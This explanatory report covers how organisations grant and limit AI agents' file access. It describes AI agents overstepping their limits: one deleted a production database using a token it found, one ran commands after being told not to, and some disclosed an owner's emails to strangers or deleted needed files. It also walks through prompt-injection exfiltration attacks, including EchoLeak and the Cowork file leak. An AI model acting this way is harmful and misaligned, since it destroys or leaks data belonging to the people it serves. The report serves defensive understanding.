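# AI agents and company files: how organisations with strict data-security duties grant, limit and refuse access

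## What it means to give an AI agent access to company files

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent with access to files can open a folder of invoices, find the ones without a matching order, correct the spreadsheet that lists them and draft a letter to the supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells two such agents, Claude Cowork for office work and Claude Code for programmers. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex.

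Organisations mostly want these agents for routine work. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists jobs such as sorting hundreds of downloads into folders, turning receipts into an expense report and pulling action items out of meeting transcripts. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reports that the vast majority of Cowork use came from outside engineering teams, and that operations, marketing, finance and legal staff mostly handed over the work surrounding their main tasks, such as project updates, slide decks and bursts of research. Anthropic sells the product and published no numbers with these claims, so they are better evidence of what people use Cowork for than of how common those uses are.

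Banks, insurers, hospitals, law firms, universities and government departments have the same paperwork, often more of it, and also hold account records, medical notes, privileged letters, student files and data on citizens, which law or professional rules oblige them to protect. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advised organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* similarly instructs users of the company's Cowork product to avoid granting access to files with sensitive information. Cowork is also off by default for customers that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

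If a hospital or bank followed that advice literally, it could give an agent access to few files. Whether narrower access is defensible depends on how the agent reaches the files and what it can complete there before anyone else can approve or stop it.

### An agent beside an employee and a program

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Software called a harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which it acts. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

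Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a contract. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model's reply names a tool and a file. The harness opens the file and passes the text back to the model, which either requests another action or writes the summary. This loop can repeat many times without human intervention.

If the model runs on a provider's servers, reading a file normally means sending its text to the provider. But an agent can change files without sending their contents to the provider. For example, it can write a script that renames or deletes a thousand documents on a laptop and returns one line of output to the model. A promise about where data goes therefore doesn't stop an agent from damaging or deleting files.

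OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay it or ask about it. Conventional software applies rules its developers set in advance and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing.

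The employee, the program and the agent respond differently to unplanned events. In OpenAI's example, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone more senior, while the program stops. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. That payment could pass every technical check, with the vendor on the approved list and the amount within the limit, even though nobody authorised the company to enter a new contract.

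OpenAI's example is hypothetical, and it makes the employee and the program look more reliable than they are. Employees also overstep, and a badly written program can quickly pay many wrong invoices. Even so, an organisation can rely on an employee's sense of where the job ends and on a program's inability to leave its path. It can rely on neither with an agent, which is why OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. The same problem arises with files. A colleague who has permission to delete anything in a shared folder knows that "tidy this up" does not cover last year's audit papers, but the permission settings don't record that limit.

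### Four routes to the files

Most office staff will encounter agent file access through a connected folder, which is a folder on a user's computer that the user or an administrator has opened to an agent. In Cowork, the employee picks the folders and so largely decides what content the agent can reach. Anthropic states that Claude can read and write files only in those folders. The company's administrators decide whether Cowork is available and which network addresses it may contact.

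In Claude Cowork, where a file's text goes depends on the type of session. In a cloud session the agent works on Anthropic's servers and fetches local files through the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, those servers process any local file that the agent opens. In a local session the harness runs on the laptop, but OpenAI warns that locally run harnesses in general may still send prompts, retrieved text and tool results to the model provider. Cloud sessions are off by default on Anthropic's Enterprise plan and on by default on its Team plan, so two firms that use Cowork may have quite different arrangements because they are on different plans.

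A connector links an agent to another system, such as a document store or mailbox. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* describes a typical design. An owner of the company's Claude account must enable the connector, and an administrator of the company's Microsoft directory must consent for the whole organisation. Each employee then signs in, and the agent can reach only what that employee could already open.

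Someone who has spent ten years at a firm can usually open far more files than they ever look at, and a search tool can find all of them. Administrators can switch off whole categories, such as email or SharePoint (Microsoft's shared document store), but they cannot limit the connector to chosen SharePoint sites, because its search covers the company's entire Microsoft environment. The original files stay with Microsoft. The connector retrieves documents only when a query calls for them and keeps no cache of files, but Anthropic does retain copies of any retrieved passages that form part of a stored chat.

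A service account is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. It suits overnight jobs and archives that no single employee owns, but it can also widen the software's access. For example, an application that holds Microsoft's Files.Read.All permission on behalf of a signed-in user can read the files that user can open. If the application holds the permission under its own identity, no employee's access limits it, and it can read any file in the organisation's Microsoft environment. Only an administrator can consent to this wider version.

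Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector does not support this kind of access, so an organisation that wants it must build or buy other software. What the provider receives depends on which files the harness opens and passes on, not on the account itself. A job that summarises a whole archive will pass on a great deal.

The last route is a command shell, the text window in which a developer types instructions to a laptop or server. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that can help with anything the user can do from the command line. Such an agent can reach whatever the developer's login allows on that machine, which may include passwords, other projects and live systems, unless the harness sets a tighter limit. OpenAI offers three modes for Codex. In the first, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the second, it can also edit files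 and run routine commands inside a chosen workspace. Network access stays off in this mode unless someone enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The third mode has no restrictions, and its name includes the word "danger".

An employer can limit which modes its developers may choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration that permits only the two restricted modes, along with a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar web domains.

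A shell agent can send out more than the code a user asks about, because it chooses which files to search and open to answer the question. A question about one function can lead it to open a settings file three folders away. Defra's *Claude Code*, a guide on the UK environment department's GitHub pages, therefore understates what is sent when it says that only the code users ask about goes for analysis. The guide also says that the full codebase is not stored remotely. This is fair for sessions that run on the developer's machine, but not for the web version, where Anthropic clones the repository to a virtual machine that it manages. Anthropic's *Data usage* confirms that Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. For commercial customers, the company normally keeps the data for 30 days, though an Enterprise customer can arrange for no retention.

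### Reading, creating, changing, deleting and running

"Access" consists of five rights: to read, create, change and delete files, and to run programs. Security specialists sort harm by whether it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the data. Integrity means that the data stay correct and that nobody alters them without authority. Availability means that people can get the data when they need them.

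Permission to read files puts confidentiality at risk. Permission to create or change them puts integrity at risk, for example through a false record or an overwritten formula. Deletion mainly threatens availability, but it also harms integrity when a missing entry makes the rest of a record misleading. Permission to run programs threatens all three, because a program can do whatever its login permits. An agent that has lost its delete tool but kept a shell can still delete any file its login permits it to delete. A permission can also cause harm outside its usual category. An agent that can only read and create files can still breach confidentiality by saving a summary of a restricted file in a folder open to the whole company.

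The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent with more access than its task requires. An organisation wants the agent to install security patches and grants it write access across the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply the patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The patch requires only the right to change certain program files, but the organisation has also given the agent the right to destroy the record of who has been on its network.

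Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector has separate tools to create, replace, rename, move, copy and delete files, but all six rely on a single Microsoft permission. An administrator who wants an agent to create files but not delete them cannot do this by restricting that permission, and must instead use the controls on individual tools that Anthropic added for this purpose. The delete tool moves items to the recycle bin, from which people can normally recover them.

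Approval rules also depend on the labels that connector makers attach to their tools. By default, Anthropic's Cowork does not allow standing approval for any tool that isn't labelled read-only, and Anthropic reports that most custom connectors label none of their tools this way. OpenAI guarantees an approval step for destructive connector actions only if the tool is labelled destructive.

### Reach, blast radius and the maximum completed effect

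OpenAI proposes three measures of how much harm an agent could do, which a manager cannot judge from a list of its rights alone. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and outside destinations available to the agent. The blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before someone or something else must decide.

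OpenAI applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the agent uses the permissions of an employee who can open 40,000 customer files (an invented figure), and today's task concerns one customer.

| Set-up | Customer files within reach | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send email by itself | 40,000 | Any customer's data goes to any address |
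| A person approves each email, but the agent can open any web address | 40,000 | Customer data leaves inside a web request, and no approval prompt appears |
| A person approves each email, and no other way out exists | 40,000 | A draft with the wrong customer's data waits in the mailbox |
| The same approval, with access to one case folder | 1 | A bad draft about the right customer |

Requiring approval for outgoing email achieves almost nothing in the second row, because an agent can also send text out by putting it into a web address that it requests. It may do so because a document it has read contains hidden instructions (prompt injection). OpenAI notes more generally that approval can limit sending but cannot undo the reading or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. A calendar invitation can also carry text to an outsider, which is presumably why Anthropic's Microsoft connector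 rules out standing approval for creating calendar events as well as for sending mail.

The third row has a small maximum completed effect but a larger blast radius. A hurried employee may approve the bad draft, and the provider may already hold text from files unrelated to the task. Only the smaller folder in the last row reduces that exposure, because the agent can read less.

The table also assumes that a person approves the agent's actions. In Cowork's automatic mode, an automated check reviews many actions that would otherwise wait for the user, and Anthropic acknowledges that this check can miss risky ones. New tasks on the Enterprise plan mostly start in manual mode, but employees can switch to automatic mode unless their administrator has removed the option. A bank that has approved the arrangement in the third row may therefore be using one closer to the first row.

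## How confidential files leak through an agent

An agent can leak confidential files in two main ways. It can show an employee a file that the organisation has shared too widely, or it can follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document and send files out of the organisation. Security specialists call this unauthorised transfer exfiltration. Oversharing needs no attacker and usually keeps the data inside the company, but it also affects how much an attacker could take.

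### Files that were already open to too many people

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. According to Microsoft, it shows people only data they already have permission to view. But if someone forgot to restrict access to a confidential folder, Copilot will search that folder too.

Suppose a personnel manager saved a list of planned redundancies in 2019 and shared it with the whole company because that was quicker than naming six colleagues. Nobody else knew the file existed, so nobody else opened it. An employee now asks Copilot what is planned for her department, and the answer includes the list. Nobody has changed a permission or broken into anything. The file was protected only by being hard to find, and a good search tool removes that protection.

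Microsoft acknowledges in its advice to SharePoint administrators that Copilot draws on broadly shared files users did not know about, and that users may therefore think Copilot exposed those files. In its Copilot deployment blueprint, Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks organisations encounter, without giving an incident count.

Most of these errors come from settings and not from malice, according to Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's own blog. The usual causes are:

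- sites whose privacy setting admits everyone in the organisation
- a default sharing option of "everyone"
- folders or files whose permissions no longer match those of the site above them
- sharing with a built-in group that contains all staff
- files without a sensitivity label, the tag that tells other software how to protect them

A 2026 presentation from Microsoft lists the same five causes.

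Microsoft recommends that organisations start with an optional pilot, in which a few users get Copilot with access to no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites. They then widen the rollout while repairing permissions, and keep checking those permissions afterwards. Administrators can also block Copilot and other agents from a whole site or from files with certain sensitivity labels.

These tools can miss the redundancy list. Blocking a site doesn't change its permissions, so Minasyan suggests it as a temporary measure while someone fixes the files. A rule based on labels cannot catch a file until a person or automatic labelling has labelled it. Microsoft's default risk assessment runs weekly on the 100 most active sites, but a forgotten spreadsheet from 2019 is probably on a quiet one. To check quiet sites, an administrator has to order a custom assessment or use the separate tool for inactive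 sites.

Oversharing can also delay a rollout. Microsoft (2025) told its partners that when users come across confidential data, they lose trust and the IT department often has to slow or pause deployment. In the same notice, Microsoft said that controlling oversharing sometimes allows a company-wide rollout within two to four weeks. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a reason to make the clean-up sound quick. An organisation with twenty years of shared folders may well need longer.

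### How a planted instruction becomes a leak

A prompt injection is text placed in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one body of text, with no dependable marker of which parts it should obey. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, contrast this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defend a form by accepting only input in a fixed format, but this defence doesn't work for ordinary language, where an order looks much like any other sentence.

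A typical leak has four steps:

1. An outsider puts instructions into something the organisation will take in, such as an email, a job application, a supplier's document or a web page. A human reader may see nothing odd, or nothing at all if the text is tiny and white.
2. An employee gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent opens the planted document in the course of it.
3. The agent treats the planted text as part of its task and collects other material that its permissions allow it to read.
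4. The agent puts that material into something that leaves the organisation, such as an email, an upload or a request to a web address. The outsider collects it at the other end.

The employee may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) points out that users tend to look only at an agent's final response, which can look normal even when the attack has already done its damage.

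A leak of this kind can happen only if the same agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent can't reach private data, the attacker gains nothing worth having. If it reads nothing an outsider could have written, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the attacker can't obtain the data but could still make the agent damage files.

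An agent's job determines whether an organisation can remove its access to private data, its exposure to outside content or its ability to send data out. An agent that answers press enquiries from published reports needs no private data. An agent that searches a hospital board's minutes may need no outside content, as long as the folder it searches contains no letters from the public. An agent that tidies patient records may need no network connection or mailbox. An agent that manages email is the hardest case, because the mailbox contains both confidential messages and messages from strangers, and the agent has to send mail.

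The removal also has to be complete. Microsoft and Anthropic had both restricted the ways out of their products when researchers found a gap.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak an organisation's data, a flaw it named EchoLeak. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched the employee's mailbox when it answered questions.

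*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past several safeguards in turn. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections, but it missed the attacker's email because the wording seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The email also covered many everyday workplace subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the employee asked about.

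The planted text made Copilot, which couldn't send email by itself, include an image in its answer, with confidential text written into the image's web address. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the request alone would deliver the text to whoever ran that address. The attack got past two of Microsoft's defences. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The page loaded images only from a list of approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service passed the data along.

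Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click a link or open an attachment. It worked only if the victim used Copilot and Copilot retrieved the email. The attack could then take anything Copilot was working with at the time, including the chat history and any files it had fetched to answer the question.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, and no theft using it is known. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. It published the flaw on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers largely have to trust Microsoft on this, because it runs the service. Aim Labs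 also knew of no affected customer, and it had no reason to play down the danger because it sells protection against such attacks.

Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. An organisation could have set up Copilot exactly as Microsoft advised and still been exposed until Microsoft fixed the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of a prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, and later events favour his view. In May 2026 Willison (2026) passed on a report about Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain outside images, and opening such an email could leak links that let anyone who had them download the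 user's files. The exemption from approval made this leak possible, though it looked harmless because the agent was writing only to its own user.

In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in the same general category as EchoLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, although its numerical score of 6.5 was lower than EchoLeak's. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it had been fully mitigated. Microsoft can fix each flaw once someone reports it, but customers cannot infer from one fix that other flaws have been fixed.

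### The file leak in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration in which Cowork sent a user's file to an attacker. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the laptop, and allowed outgoing traffic only to approved domains.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file found online. The Word file poses as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for the agent, and contains a planted instruction in white one-point type. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, the agent uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to an Anthropic account that the attacker controls. Cowork never asks the user to approve the upload.

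The list of approved domains did not stop the transfer because it included Anthropic's own service. The planted text supplied the attacker's key to that service, so the file went to the attacker's account (Willison, 2026). This is a general weakness of egress control, the rules on where a program may send data, because an attacker can hold an account on a trustworthy domain.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it got a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to send out customer records by the same route, using a planted integration guide for software developers.

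PromptArmor credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with finding the weakness in Claude's chat product and reporting it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but did not fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 and places it in Claude Code instead. On either account, Anthropic knew of the problem when it launched Cowork, an office product with the same weakness.

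PromptArmor used files it had prepared and named no victim, so this too was a demonstration. It is less clear than in Microsoft's case whether the flaw has been fixed. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. An organisation that plans to use Cowork should ask Anthropic whether the update shipped and whether it blocks uploads to other customers' accounts.

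Following Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive files away from Cowork would have prevented this leak, because Cowork would have had no private data to expose. Anthropic had also told users to watch for suspicious actions, but that is hard for an office worker who cannot see the planted text and is not asked for approval. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic was meanwhile promoting Cowork as a way to organise the desktop, where many people keep sensitive files.

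### Disclosure to a stranger who asks

An outsider can sometimes get confidential files out of an agent without using hidden text. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine with an email account, file storage and a command shell, and talked to people through the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and in most of the tests the researchers examined what it would do for someone else.

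One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, told it that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. He then asked for the messages themselves, and Ash supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

In another test, the team planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in a fictional owner's mailbox. The agent refused when a stranger asked directly for the social security number. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over, including all of those details. A filter or refusal triggered by the name of a secret does little to protect that secret when it appears in a routine message, such as one about a shoe refund.

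This case had all three ingredients too. The mailbox held the private data, the stranger's message was the untrusted content, and the agent's reply was the channel through which the data left. A software rule that only the owner may request mail would have stopped both disclosures, however the model interpreted the request.

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Their agents also had far fewer restrictions than a bank's would, with unlimited use of the shell and no limits on their tools. The two largest email disclosures came from agents running on Kimi K2.5. The agents running on Claude also carried out most of the tasks strangers gave them, and one revealed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him. The agents did refuse some requests, including one to help fake the sender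 of an email.

### How often injections succeed

Several developers now publish the share of test attacks that succeed. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results on Gray Swan's benchmark from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results by type of task for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's August figures appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

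| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at 1 attempt, 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
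| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in content | 3.77% of attempts | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 7.03% at 1 attempt, 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% across 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% within 200, 57.1% within 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |

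Attack success rates depend as much on the test as on the model. Opus 4.8's attack success rate at one attempt is 0.5% in one row and 7.03% in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test but failed nearly one time in five when it operated a computer through the screen. A buyer who wants an agent to read supplier documents should ask for results on that kind of task, at a stated number of attempts, with the safeguards the product uses.

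In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Every model failed in some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest is only a partly independent check, because researchers He and Zharmagambetov, who report it, work at Meta, which makes models itself.

Gray Swan built the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several of the large developers. Its scenarios include stealing private data and destroying data, and Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

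When Gray Swan used only very strong attacks against Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is about nine times the contest rate, which was probably lower partly because some contestants were weaker attackers and because they had to hide the attack from the user to win.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

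Training and classifiers have made prompt injection less likely to succeed. In tests of a browser agent, Anthropic reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% with the model alone to 1.4% with improved safeguards. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

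The improvement is large, though uneven across the industry. On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI's rate within 15 attempts barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 20.8% to 20.0%. A score of zero on the 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, even if they were a random sample of what an agent will meet. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder.

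An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to three of the single-attempt rates above.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
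| 0.2% (Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark) | 3.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark) | 7.2% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests) | 43.8% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts, compared with about 350 if the chance is 0.2%. Better training forces the attacker to make many more attempts, which may be enough to defeat someone who sends the same crude message to thousands of companies. It is less reassuring for a bank that a patient criminal has targeted.

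The formula overstates the danger in most of the published tests because it treats attempts as independent, and real attempts are not. It predicts a 3.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.5 under very strong attacks, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. If attacks never succeed in half the scenarios and succeed 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average success rate per attempt is still 4.7%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in almost all of the vulnerable scenarios, which is only about 50% of the total.

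Other differences between tests and real offices favour the attacker. Someone who can buy access to the same model can rehearse the attack in private and send only the version that worked. The company then receives one email instead of a hundred, so it sees no run of failed attempts. Rehearsal is imperfect because the attacker can't see the company's files, settings or extra filters, but counting suspicious emails will still underestimate the number of attempts, n.

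A successful injection does not always cause a leak, because what the attacker gets depends on what the agent can read and send. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. If the agent from the earlier example, which could open 40,000 customer files, used the most resistant model in the table and could send email freely, 100 attempts would have an 18% chance of exposing any of those files, by the formula. An agent with the worst of the three rates would almost certainly follow the injected instructions, but the attacker would get nothing if that agent could read only one case folder and had no way to send anything out.

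## How an agent with write access destroys data

An agent that cannot send anything out can still destroy the files it can change, even without an attacker. Often, the agent meets an obstacle, such as a failed login, and treats clearing it as part of its task, although the user asked for something narrower. It then finds a way to do this, perhaps a password in a settings file or a delete command that its login already permits, and makes a change that nobody can undo.

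Until that last step, the agent does what organisations want. An agent that gave up at every failed login would be of little use, and most workarounds are harmless.

A loosely worded request can cause the same damage even when the agent meets no obstacle. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, an old settings file, held the only copy of the passwords to a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. In one run Claude Code emptied the folder, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

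### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data those firms depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also dates the deletion to 24 April. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

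The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes without touching live data. Its login details did not match the ones the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on the servers of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its job, which was confined to staging. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full control of the Railway account, including the power to delete live data. Crane says Railway never warned him of this.

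The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send Railway commands. Railway immediately deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

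On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Press reports describe 30 hours of chaos, a figure from Crane's post, where it is the time between the deletion and when he was writing. By then PocketOS was running again on the old copy, with three months of data missing. It got the rest back about two days after the deletion.

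Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and much of the coverage focused on the reply, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model has no log of its reasons to consult and writes a plausible explanation when asked for one. One of the rules it quoted is more informative. The rule prohibited destructive commands in *git*, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover a request to a hosting company.

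A broader rule might not have helped either. Crane argues that a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, so the systems it acts on have to enforce the limits. He cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands.

### Where the founder and the hosting company differ

Crane and Railway agree on the central facts, though Crane wrote before he had his data back and Railway had other customers to reassure when it replied. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command as Crane and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway executed the deletion immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay until Railway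 added one that week.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had made this the easiest choice.

Each of them is partly right. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the agent from deleting live data. But these tokens restrict only which environment the agent can reach, not what it can do there. According to Abdelwahab, only the separate login for third-party apps has finer permissions, so Crane could not have made an ordinary token that allowed the agent to manage domains but not to delete anything.

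Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the culprit was a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane had not given the agent the token, but an agent with a command shell can use a password it finds in a readable file just as if someone had given it access.

Crane was right that PocketOS's backups looked unavailable in the dashboard after the deletion, but he was wrong about which backups existed. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. PocketOS couldn't count on these at the time, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything.

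Crane and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. That figure covers the technical work but not the wait. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply.

PocketOS seems to have recovered everything. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". None of them gives record counts from before the deletion and after the recovery. Some coverage still reports three months of lost bookings, which comes from Crane's first post.

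Crane is the only source for what the agent did inside Cursor. Railway could see the request arrive but not the steps that led to it, and Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Besides PocketOS, Qu and colleagues mention an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible actions on live systems by several vendors' agents, including Claude Cowork. These cases show that the failure recurs, but not at what rate, because nobody reports the jobs that went well.

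Ji and colleagues measured how often agents change the wrong thing or change more than they need to. They wrote 69 kinds of task from the daily work of running software, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert, and based each on a documented incident or on how a real tool behaves. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run to detect either kind of error.

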